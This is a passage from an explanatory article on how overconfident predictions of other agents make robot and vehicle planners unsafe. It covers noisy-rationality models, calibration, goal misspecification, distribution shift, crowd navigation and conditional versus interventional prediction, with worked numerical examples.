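# Model mismatch and overconfident predictions of other agents as a source of unsafe behaviour

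## How machines predict other agents and plan around them

Agent modelling means giving a machine a model of what other agents, human or artificial, will do next, so that it can choose its own actions accordingly. A delivery robot needs such a model to pass people on a pavement, and a poker program needs one to decide whether to call. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define the model as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. An early example is the "fictitious play" that Brown described in 1951, in which each player predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of the other's past moves.

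In robots and vehicles, one component, the predictor, forecasts what other agents will do, and another, the planner, uses those forecasts to choose the machine's own movements. A confident but wrong forecast is dangerous because the planner may choose an action that looks safe but isn't.

### One crossing, planned many times over

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which a small quadcopter has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in a space 3.66 metres square, and the person walks at about 1 metre per second. The quadcopter must stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person, at any height. The model assumes that the person does not react to the quadcopter, so the quadcopter alone is responsible for keeping clear.

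The robot's sensors measure where the person is and how they have just moved. From these measurements, the predictor estimates the probability that the person will be in each place at each moment of the next few seconds. The planner searches through candidate routes to the robot's goal, discards those with too high a chance of collision, and keeps the best of the rest. The robot flies the first short stretch of that route, then repeats the whole process with new measurements and a new forecast. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. It makes the robot safer because the robot never has to stick to a route that looked good two seconds ago. But each new plan relies on the same predictor, so a predictor that errs in the same way every time will spoil the new plan as well. *CoCoNav* (2026), a recent system for robots in crowds, is motivated by the same concern that forecast errors matter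 whenever a planner uses forecast positions to set its clearance.

A designer could skip forecasting and make the robot avoid every place the person could physically reach. At 1 metre per second, a person in the middle of that room can get to any corner in about 2.6 seconds, while the robot needs almost 15 seconds to cross, so no route counts as safe and the robot freezes. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes forecasts of everything a person could do as overly conservative. Classical chess programs made a milder worst-case assumption, that the opponent always finds the best reply. Albrecht and Stone recount that researchers saw a model of real players' limitations could do better. Prediction gives a machine more options by treating some possible futures as too unlikely to plan for, and the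 safety of the result depends on whether those futures really are that unlikely.

### People as noisy pursuers of goals

The simplest predictors extend a person's current motion by the laws of physics. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) sets these apart from planning-based predictors, which assume that the person is heading somewhere and work out how they would get there. A very common version gives each action a probability that rises with its value to the person:

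P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

Q is the action's value to the person, given an assumption about what they want. The number β sets how strongly the forecast favours the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best one. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two justifications for it. The model is the least committed (maximum-entropy) distribution that fits certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent that must spend effort to find out which option is best. Many authors read β as the person's degree of rationality. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence instead, because a person who looks irrational may have a reason that the model leaves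 out.

In the model, the person wants to reach a goal by the shortest route, so the Q of a step is −(step length + remaining distance to the goal). If the goal is 3 metres straight ahead, for example, the person might have only two options, to step one metre forward or one metre directly to the left. The forward step leaves 2 metres to go, so its Q is −3. The left step leaves about 3.16 metres, so its Q is about −4.16. The forward step is therefore about exp(1.16β) times as likely as the left step.

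| β | Step forward | Step left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 0.0009% (about 1 in 110,000) |

Fisac and colleagues compared a low setting of 0.05 with a high setting of 10. The person, the goal and the Q values are the same in every row.

To look further ahead, the predictor applies the formula again from each position the person might have reached, weights the results by the probability of that position, and sums them. This yields a map of likely positions for each future moment, narrow when β is high and broad when it is low. When the goal is also unknown, as it often is, the predictor keeps a list of candidate goals and shifts probability among them as it observes new steps. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves, for robots that infer what people want from their choices, that a higher assumed β concentrates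 probability on fewer explanations. The same algebra applies to goals inferred from steps, so a predictor with a high β can put most of the probability on one goal after too few steps.

Whatever the value of β, the formula also wrongly lowers the probability of one option when near-copies of another are added. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person with two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on each side. The model gives each route a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right, almost identical to the one already there, each of the four gets 0.25. The predicted chance of going left halves, although nothing about the person has changed.

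### Networks that output several futures

The other main kind of predictor, a neural network, needs no explicit assumption about goals. It takes in the recent tracks of the people and vehicles in a scene, often with a map, and predicts their future trajectories using patterns learned from recordings. Such networks now dominate the large motion-prediction benchmarks, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025). Hand-built models do well where layouts are fixed and behaviour is routine, but they struggle in a crowded roundabout, where no designer can write down all the rules.

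The traffic predictor in *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the usual design. One part of the network condenses the scene into an internal summary, and another part uses it to produce K trajectories, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the person in the room, it might assign 0.7 to walking straight on, 0.2 to turning left towards the door and 0.1 to stopping. The network must learn to produce several trajectories even though each recording contains only the one future that happened. Unless the network adds spread around its trajectories, a future that resembles none of them gets zero probability.

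Zhou and colleagues do not require the scores to sum to 1 because, they argue, a planner needs only their ranking. But a planner that compares the risk of collision with a fixed limit needs more than a ranking. *GContextFormer* (2025) converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. This is the noisy-rationality formula with a learned score in place of βQ. The softmax makes the numbers sum to 1, but it does not ensure that trajectories given a probability of 0.2 happen one time in five.

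Other networks output a Gaussian distribution for each future moment, which gives a most likely position and an ellipse of spread around it. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tests networks of this kind that take 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's track and forecast the next 4.8 seconds.

### How much risk the planner accepts

Given a forecast, the planner still needs a rule for how much risk to take. A chance constraint is a rule that the predicted probability of a collision must stay below a set limit. de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, write it in this form for a robot among pedestrians:

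P(the robot keeps a distance of at least r from everyone, at every moment of the plan) ≥ 1 − ε

Fisac and colleagues set the limit, ε, at 1%, but they leave the choice to the system's designer or operator because a stricter limit reduces progress.

Suppose the robot's quickest route passes through the spot on the person's left, so they collide if the person steps left. When β is 0.05, the predicted risk is 49% and the planner rejects the route. It starts accepting the route when β reaches just under 4, and by a β of 10 the predicted risk is less than a thousandth of the limit.

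It also matters whether the limit on collision risk covers each moment or the whole route. If the risk is 1% at each of twelve future moments, the chance of a collision along the route can be anywhere from 1% to 12%, depending on how often the same predicted movements lead to a collision at more than one moment. Fisac and colleagues use the largest single-moment risk as their estimate for the route. They acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk, and they rely on replanning to compensate. De Groot and colleagues limit the risk of the whole route. Their planner samples complete trajectories for all the pedestrians from the forecast and looks for a route that avoids them, though it may discard a few of the most restrictive. Errors in the forecast affect both methods. De Groot and colleagues note that when a prediction model supplies the probabilities, the guarantee applies to the estimated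 distribution, which may differ from the true one.

### When a predicted probability is right

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Under the simple definition in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), about 60 of every 100 events with a forecast of 0.6 should occur. Overconfidence means giving outcomes a lower probability than their actual frequency. Suppose that people in the situation in the table step left 5 times in 100, perhaps to greet someone. The forecast with β at 10 then understates the probability of that outcome by a factor of more than 5,000. The forecast with β at 0.05 is underconfident because it gives the step to the left far too much probability. A β of about 2.5 would match the frequency, and the planner would then reject the route because 5% is over its limit.

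A calibrated forecast can still be a poor one. If 5% of people step left, a predictor that gives every person a 5% chance of stepping left is perfectly calibrated, but it never picks out the person who is about to do it. Höltgen gives the example of a forecaster who always quotes the average frequency of rain. This forecaster is calibrated, but more refined forecasts help people make better decisions. Statisticians say that such a forecaster's predictions lack sharpness.

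For positions, accuracy usually means the average distance between the predicted and the true position. Calibration means that a region drawn to contain the person 99% of the time does so. (*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses an equivalent check. It fits a factor that rescales the predicted spread to match what happened, and if the factor widens the spread, the predictor was overconfident.) Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured both properties on recordings of real pedestrians. In the HOTEL scene, the established network Social-LSTM was off by only 34 centimetres on average, but its 99% regions contained the person 84% of the time. The network was overconfident about rare outcomes, which a collision limit depends on.

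In a scene known as ETH, a network trained with the researchers' own calibration method had an average error of 3.25 metres, against 1.14 for the standard version. But its prediction regions missed their intended coverage by 6 percentage points on average, instead of 16. A simulated robot that planned with these less accurate forecasts hit pedestrians in 9% of trials, against 20% with the standard ones. These are small numbers, roughly four collisions against nine in 44 trials. Better calibration also does not always reduce collisions. In another scene, HOTEL, the better-calibrated Social-LSTM led to slightly more collisions than the original, 9% against 5%.

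### Randomness in the model and error outside it

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain even with the best possible model. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about which model is best, and more data can reduce it. A single probability can hide the difference. The probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and averaging over every possible bias gives the same probability for a coin about which nothing is known. Similarly, a model may give a pedestrian a 50% chance of going left and a 50% chance of going right because a thousand recorded walkers split evenly, or because it has no data on walkers at all.

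Some errors do not appear in the forecast's spread. In one test by Fisac and colleagues, coffee is spilled on the floor between a person and their goal, and the robot's model includes the goal but not the spill. The person walks around the coffee. The forecast allows for some wandering off the straight line but treats it as noise, although the person is turning for a good reason and will keep to the detour until they are past the spill. This is model mismatch, a difference between how a predictor models an agent's behaviour and how the agent actually behaves. Engineers also use the term for errors in a machine's model of its own motion, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does.

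Learning methods usually assume that the right model is among the candidates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the risk of this assumption being wrong is "simply ignored" because it is so hard to measure. Large neural networks reduce this risk, since they can represent almost any pattern, but they still have to find the right one from their data, and much uncertainty remains where data are sparse.

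The harm a mismatch causes depends partly on how confident the robot is in its model. Fisac and colleagues simulated the robot's flight against recorded walks by 16 people. In the coffee-spill run they illustrate, the robot with high confidence (β fixed at 10) keeps to its course and comes dangerously close to the person, while the robot with low confidence (β fixed at 0.05) swings far out of its way. Across the recorded walks around the spill, however, both fixed settings let the robot come closer to people than a version that re-estimated β as it flew.

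## Why learned forecasts of behaviour come out too confident

A predictor with a list of possible goals divides all its probability among them. When a person heads for a goal that isn't on the list, the predictor favours whichever listed goal best fits their steps, even if the fit is poor, and it can assign that goal almost all the probability within a few steps. Predictors also become overconfident when they assume that people choose better than they really do, when their training data contain few unusual events, and when they receive a wrong description of the person.

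### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose a robot's list of a person's possible goals contains only A and B, and the robot starts with equal probability on each. The person is walking to a third place, C, which isn't on the list. A step towards C has a probability of only 2% for someone going to A and 0.1% for someone going to B. After each step, the robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of that step given the goal, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

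| Steps seen | Probability of the steps if the goal is A | Probability of the steps if the goal is B | Odds of A against B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.0001% | 400 to 1 | 99.75% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.0000001% | 8,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

After three steps, the robot assigns a 99.99% probability to the person going to A, even though someone going to A would take those three steps only 8 times in a million. The rescaling discards this warning because it keeps only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B.

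If the list had included C with an initial probability of just 1%, and each step were 90% likely for someone going there, C would be about 1,800 times as likely as A after three steps. Even random wandering, with a step in any of eight directions equally likely, would be 244 times as likely as A if the two had started with equal probability. The robot also treats each step as separate evidence when it multiplies the probabilities. Someone who has decided to go to C takes all three steps for the same reason, so the robot counts one decision three times.

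Statisticians describe the long-run result with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is the average, over what really happens, of

log(true probability ÷ model's probability)

If the person is certain to step towards C each time, the divergence is log(1 ÷ 0.02), or 3.9, for A and log(1 ÷ 0.001), or 6.9, for B. The difference of 3.0 is the logarithm of 20, the factor by which each step shifts the odds towards A. How fast the robot becomes certain of A depends only on this difference, so it would be just as fast if the two probabilities were 0.02% and 0.001%, even though both goals would then fit a hundred times worse.

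Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, under certain conditions, Bayesian beliefs concentrate near the candidate models with the smallest divergence from the truth. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that beliefs may never settle if several candidates tie for the smallest divergence. Berk (1970) gave conditions in *Consistency a Posteriori* under which beliefs do converge to a single point.

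Beliefs that never settle can still be confident at any given moment. Suppose C lies midway between A and B, and each step is as likely to multiply the odds by 20 as to divide them by 20. The evidence favours neither goal, but after 100 steps there is a 92% chance that the odds are at least 400 to 1 in favour of one of them.

A wrong model can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the example of a model that estimates an average while assuming the wrong spread in the data. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 3, its 95% interval contains the true average only 49% of the time. If the true value is 0.5, the interval is too wide and contains the average 99.99% of the time. Collecting more data narrows the interval but does not change these percentages.

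Robot designers cannot list every goal a person might have. Fisac and colleagues tested this problem by asking people to walk to two goals in the robot's model and then back to their starting point, which was not in the model. The first two legs fitted the model, but the third looked irrational under it. Their other examples are a person searching for a misplaced object and a person pacing while on the phone, neither of whom is walking to a destination.

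### People who choose less well than the model expects

A predictor whose list of possible goals includes the right one can still expect people to pursue it more efficiently than they do. In the noisy-rationality formula, this means β is too high. Language models, which researchers now use in place of people in surveys and economic simulations, often make a similar error.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of how well the language models of 2024 predicted people's choices. The test used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a sure $5 against an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected value". People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When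 asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people did.

The predictions were also too certain. In a check on 1,000 of the choices, models that reasoned first gave the same answer every time, even at a setting meant to produce variety. If 60% of people take a gamble, the forecast is therefore either 100% or 0%. Reasoning slightly raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and people's choices, from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the mean squared error, from 0.137 to 0.160.

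People make the same mistake about each other. In a second experiment, the models used a person's choices to infer what that person wanted, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A designer who judges a forecast by whether it sounds plausible may therefore miss the error.

Newer models' answers still vary too little. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared models with 1,000 American households on a survey asking how they would respond to an unexpected 10% rise or fall in earnings. Each question had seven possible answers. For all but two of the language models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers was between 1.22 and 2.47. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored better, at 0.66.

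The same researchers repeated a field experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between an ordinary office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually. The language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. A noisy-rationality predictor with a very high β would switch in the same way. (Part of the smoothness in the human curve comes from applicants wanting different things, so a low β may describe the group better than it describes any one applicant.)

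Some of this false certainty comes from asking for a single answer. Saxena and colleagues also tested "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The four strongest matched the spread of human behaviour more closely than the language models did in all three of the study's settings, although the language models were better at predicting the most common human answers in economic games.

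*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of 20 models, compared how much the models' predictions varied with how much real people's behaviour varied in games and surveys. The leading general-purpose models also showed too little variation, reproducing only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread of these, although its average was the closest to the human one. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93%. If a planner used a forecast with only 53% of the human standard deviation, a region meant to contain 95% of people would contain about 70%, assuming the average was correct and the distribution normal.

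That calculation is a harsh test of the models because it treats a collection of single guesses as a probability forecast. Good guesses about individuals should vary less than people do, since they leave out whatever nobody could have predicted. But anyone who simulates a crowd by collecting such guesses will get a crowd that varies too little.

Excess rationality may not explain the whole problem. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to judge the likely outcome of 121 board games, most of them new, before anyone had played. The judgements of OpenAI's GPT-5 fit the mathematically optimal outcomes better than those of its earlier o3 (R² of 0.82, up from 0.71), but fit people's judgements less well. In the single-person business experiments of *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models also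 came closer on average to the best decisions than people did.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of 15 studies, found, however, that models often play closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do but are also often fairer and more cooperative. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a purely self-interested player never would, compared with 37% for people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger models make more human-like choices in tasks about preferences and more rational ones in tasks about beliefs. These studies mostly concern what models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence of how they predict others will act. The lack of variety is the more consistent finding, and it leads directly to overconfidence.

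### What likelihood training and average errors leave out

Most neural predictors that output Gaussian distributions learn by maximising likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the recorded futures get as much probability as possible. For a position in one dimension, with an error e between forecast and truth and a predicted spread σ, training minimises the average of

log σ + e² ÷ (2σ²)

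The first term rewards a narrow forecast, and the second penalises it for missing. For a given set of errors, the loss is lowest when σ equals their root-mean-square size, so in principle it discourages overconfidence.

A network learns how much spread to give its forecasts from its errors on the training data, and a flexible network can fit those recordings more closely than it will fit new ones. If its typical error in predicting a person's position is 20 centimetres in training and 50 centimetres in use, and it has learned a spread of 20 centimetres, its 95% intervals will contain the person's position only 57% of the time.

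Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the loss function. They argue that a network can lower the loss more easily by improving the central forecast than by learning a meaningful spread. They also argue that the loss pushes the error, measured in units of the spread, towards zero, when a correct forecast should often have larger errors. Their results fit the second argument poorly. A network can shrink this scaled error simply by widening the spread, and the one they tested with an extra penalty on the scaled error produced forecasts that were too wide. Regions meant to contain 39% of true positions contained 74%.

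A forecast can also be overconfident because its distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose nine in ten people stray from the predicted position with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in each direction, and the tenth, who turns off, strays with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The single Gaussian with the highest likelihood has a standard deviation of 37 centimetres. Its 39% region contains 74% of people, so it is underconfident about ordinary walkers. Its 99% region contains only 95%, and nearly everyone outside it is a person who turned, whose position must be forecast correctly to avoid collisions.

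Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured coverage for four networks trained in the standard way. The table gives averages over four scenes, with each network trained and tested on recordings from the same scene.

| Network | Average position error | Found in 39% regions | Found in 86% regions | Found in 99% regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 1.06 m | 48% | 77% | 89% |
| Social-LSTM | 0.95 m | 54% | 78% | 89% |
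| Social-STGCNN | 1.48 m | 42% | 72% | 88% |
| DSTIGCN | 0.56 m | 37% | 62% | 77% |

All four models are overconfident about large deviations. DSTIGCN, a network from 2025, is both the most accurate and the most overconfident. Its 99% regions contained the person only 62% of the time in the ETH scene, which has few recordings. Small training sets explain part of the problem, but the average without ETH is still only about 82%.

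The usual scores do not reveal overconfidence. Neither average displacement error, the mean position error over the forecast, nor final displacement error, the position error at its last moment, depends on the predicted spread. Researchers also often let a network draw 20 trajectories and score only the closest, which gives credit for including the true future however little probability the network assigned to it.

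Rare mistakes also have little effect on an average. If a predictor is off by 30 centimetres for 99 people and by 5 metres for the hundredth, its average error is 35 centimetres. Likelihood is only slightly more sensitive. Suppose one person in 1,000 turns suddenly into the road and the network puts the probability at one in 100,000, so a planner using the forecast underestimates the risk by a factor of 100. The average loss rises by only 0.0036 nats, less than half the increase from making a one-dimensional Gaussian forecast 10% too wide.

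### Scenes the network has not seen

Distribution shift makes calibration worse, though displacement error may rise only slightly. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained DSTIGCN on three scenes and tested it on a fourth, holding out each scene in turn. Compared with training and testing in the same scene, the average position error rose 11%, from 0.56 to 0.62 metres. The calibration error, the average gap between intended and observed coverage, rose 80%, from 10.9 to 19.6 percentage points.

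| Test scene | Position error, same scene | Position error, unseen scene | Calibration error, same scene | Calibration error, unseen scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.14 m | 0.93 m | 15.7 points | 27.4 points |
| HOTEL | 0.23 m | 0.56 m | 7.3 points | 15.0 points |
| ZARA | 0.32 m | 0.36 m | 8.9 points | 10.3 points |
| UNIV | 0.53 m | 0.62 m | 11.1 points | 25.5 points |

Training on the other scenes gave the network more examples and improved its central forecasts in ETH, but its regions there became less reliable. Someone who looked only at position error would conclude that the new training had helped.

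These figures combine underconfidence and overconfidence, so they do not show how much of the increase came from overconfidence, the dangerous kind of error. They also come from one network and four small collections of pedestrian recordings. Still, calibration error also rose in the version of DSTIGCN that the researchers trained for calibration, from 5.6 to 15.2 points, which is more than the standard version had in familiar scenes. Good calibration in one place is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in another.

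### Wrong descriptions and longer forecasts

A predictor depends on other software for an agent's type, position and speed. If those inputs are wrong, even a perfect model of pedestrians can give a confident forecast for something that is not a pedestrian.

Suppose a robot's sensor data give a 70% chance that a shape is a pedestrian and a 30% chance that it is a cyclist. On the robot's planned route, the chance of a collision is 0.1% if it is a pedestrian and 40% if it is a cyclist. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 12%. If the system passes only the likelier label to the predictor, the forecast ignores the 30% chance of a cyclist, so the planner calculates a risk of 0.1% and accepts the route under a 1% limit.

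Errors in position and speed matter more the further ahead the robot looks. If the robot estimates a person's speed at 1 metre per second and the true speed is 1.3, the forecast is wrong by 30 centimetres after one second and by 1.44 metres after 4.8 seconds. In the tests by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, which also used a 4.8-second horizon, DSTIGCN's error in familiar scenes averaged 0.56 metres over the whole forecast and was 1.14 metres at the end. The final error was about twice the average, which is roughly what steady growth would produce.

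A forecast becomes overconfident when its errors grow faster than its predicted spread. Many models treat the deviation at each step as independent noise. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the predicted spread grows only with the square root of the number of steps. But a mistake about an agent's speed or destination adds error in the same direction at every step, so the actual error grows faster.

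For example, a forecast of 12 steps that assumes independent noise of 10 centimetres per step in each direction has a predicted spread of about 35 centimetres by the end. A person who drifts 10 centimetres to the left of the forecast at every step ends up 1.2 metres away. Under the forecast, the chance of a deviation that large is about 1 in 400, although no single step was unusual. The person walking around the spilled coffee in the previous section drifts like this because each step of the detour has the same cause.

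### What more data can fix

More recordings help most when the model could represent the right behaviour but has seen too little of it. If one pedestrian in 1,000 turns suddenly into the road, a dataset needs about 3,000 recorded crossings to have a 95% chance of including even one case. Estimating the rate reasonably well takes perhaps a hundred cases, or about 100,000 crossings. Recording that many is feasible for a company with a large fleet of cars but much harder for a laboratory filming one street.

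More data tends to improve forecasts of a population more than forecasts of individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two language models further on about 649,000 records of human behaviour. The models' match to the distribution of people's answers improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions for particular people improved by only 4% to 12%. The test items were new but came from the same kinds of sources as the training data, so the gains may be smaller in unfamiliar situations.

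The information a robot lacks when it has to pass a particular person is often something its sensors or model leave out. A robot that cannot detect spilled coffee can learn from a large set of recordings how often people leave the straight path for no visible reason, and widen its forecasts by the right amount on average. But it cannot tell which person is about to turn, and the average will be wrong in a building where spills are more common.

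When a model lacks the right hypothesis, more data can make it more confident in a wrong one. In the example with goals A and B, a fourth step towards C raises the odds for A from 8,000 to 1 to 160,000 to 1. The robot needs C on its list of goals, or at least a hypothesis broad enough to cover unexpected destinations. It could revise its model as it watches, but Fisac and colleagues note that limited sensing and scarce data on the person restrict how far it can do so without overfitting.

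Recordings also show only what people did under the conditions at the time. A million hours of recordings from streets without robots contain no examples of how pedestrians behave when a robot approaches.

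## When the other agent reacts to the robot

A pedestrian may step aside for a robot, and a driver may slow down to let a self-driving car merge or speed up to keep it out. The predictor in the room-crossing experiments of Fisac and colleagues ignores such reactions, so the robot plans as if it alone had to avoid collisions. In a dense crowd, such a robot may not move at all. A predictor that includes reactions can instead overestimate how readily others yield. The robot then moves into the path of someone who doesn't yield, as a Google test car did in 2016 when it moved in front of a bus.

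### Robots that freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. The detours can be dangerous too. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows a run in a university cafeteria in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

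Some engineers tried to prevent freezing by narrowing the robot's forecasts. Trautman argues that this helps only in sparse crowds, because a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of where everyone is heading. Suppose three people walk towards a robot side by side, 1 metre apart, and fill a corridor. The robot must stay at least 60 centimetres from the centre of each person, but the middle of each gap is only 50 centimetres from the people on either side. If they keep to their current paths, the robot has no way through. It would fit if two neighbours each moved 10 centimetres away from the other, as people in crowds constantly do for each other.

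Trautman and Krause proposed forecasting the robot and the crowd together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, describe how this works. The predictor first makes a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. It then scores every combination of paths by multiplying the probabilities of the separate paths by a penalty factor for each pair of agents at each moment:

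1 − α × exp(−distance ÷ 2h²)

The factor is small when two agents are close together. h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The robot looks for the combination with the highest score, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested the method in the cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. They completed 488 of about 800 attempted runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one, which performed about as well as a human controlling the robot remotely. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people moved around it.

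The cooperative model has its own weakness, because it treats a wide forecast as a sign that someone will give way. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, call the spread of a person's forecast their "flexibility", but a forecast may also be wide because the predictor knows little about the person. Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight for each other and must pass 60 centimetres apart. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres for the robot's path and 40 for the person's, the most probable solution has the robot move 12 centimetres aside and the person 48. If the predictor knows less about the person and the standard deviation for the person's path rises to 60 centimetres, the robot moves only 6. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the robot leave more of the avoiding to the person, whereas it would make an ordinary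 collision-avoiding planner more cautious.

Simulations can hide this problem if the simulated people yield too easily. Trautman and Patel report that an earlier version of their planner had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. A planner trained by reinforcement learning also had no collisions in its developers' simulation but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. The recordings are a harsh test because the people in them cannot react to the robot. Real crowds probably yield less than the simulated people but more than the recorded ones.

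### How recordings exaggerate yielding

A designer could use recordings to learn how readily people yield, rather than guess. The planner would give the predictor a possible plan and get back a forecast of how others will respond. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Designers usually train such a predictor by showing it what one driver did and having it predict what the other did. This teaches it what tends to accompany an action, which can differ greatly from what the action causes.

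Suppose that half of all drivers are willing to yield at a junction. Human drivers can often tell who is willing, for example because the other car is already slowing. They therefore go first in 90% of encounters with willing drivers and in only 10% of encounters with the rest. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the numbers are:

| Encounters | Other driver willing to yield | Other driver unwilling | Share willing |
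|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver goes first | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Human driver waits | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |

A predictor trained on these encounters will estimate that 90% of drivers yield when someone goes first. If the planner goes first whenever the predicted probability of yielding is at least 80%, it will go first every time. But 50% of the drivers it meets will be unwilling to yield, five times the predicted 10%.

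The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the recordings, and recording a million more encounters would give the same 90%. That figure would also be right for a robot that chose when to go first as carefully as the human drivers did, but it is wrong for a robot that goes first regardless of what the other driver is doing.

(The example assumes that a driver's willingness is fixed. If a fifth of the unwilling drivers braked when they saw the robot pull out, the robot would meet 60% yielding, which is still far below 90%.)

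### Predicting the effect of a plan

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, call this error "overly confident anticipation" of the robot's influence on others. They distinguish between two probabilities, using notation from the theory of causality:

- P(other yields | robot goes) is the share of drivers who yield in recorded encounters where the first car went. In the example it is 90%.
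- P(other yields | do(robot goes)) is the share who would yield if the robot went whatever the circumstances. In the example it is 50%.

A conditional predictor estimates the first and an interventional predictor the second. A planner choosing an action needs the second.

The error can arise even if the predictor has the full history before the forecast begins. A driver's path over the next few seconds includes responses to what the other car does during those seconds. If the recorded driver accelerates in the third second, the other car probably slowed in the second. A predictor that receives the driver's whole path can infer the earlier slowing from the later acceleration. In effect, it predicts how people would behave if they knew the robot's plan in advance.

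Tang and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human has the right of way. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second, which would bring it to the crossing after 1.75 seconds. At its current speed, the human's car would arrive after 1.88 seconds.

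The conditional forecast came from a model in which humans drive both cars. A human in the slower car would rarely accelerate like that unless the other car had already slowed, so the model predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the simulated robot carried out the plan regardless, the human sometimes failed to yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted. The researchers chose this case to bring out the error, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs on real roads.

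They then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, an established neural predictor, using nuScenes, a dataset of real driving recordings. They divided the robot car's six-second future path into three parts and used the Shapley value to measure how much each part improved the forecast of what other road users would do in the first two seconds. The Shapley value averages the improvement from adding one part over every combination of the others. Nobody can react in the first two seconds to something the robot does later, so the last two parts should not improve the forecast.

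| Part of the robot's path | Reduction in average error, original network | Reduction, modified network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 1.48 cm | 0.53 cm |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.49 cm | 0.00 cm |
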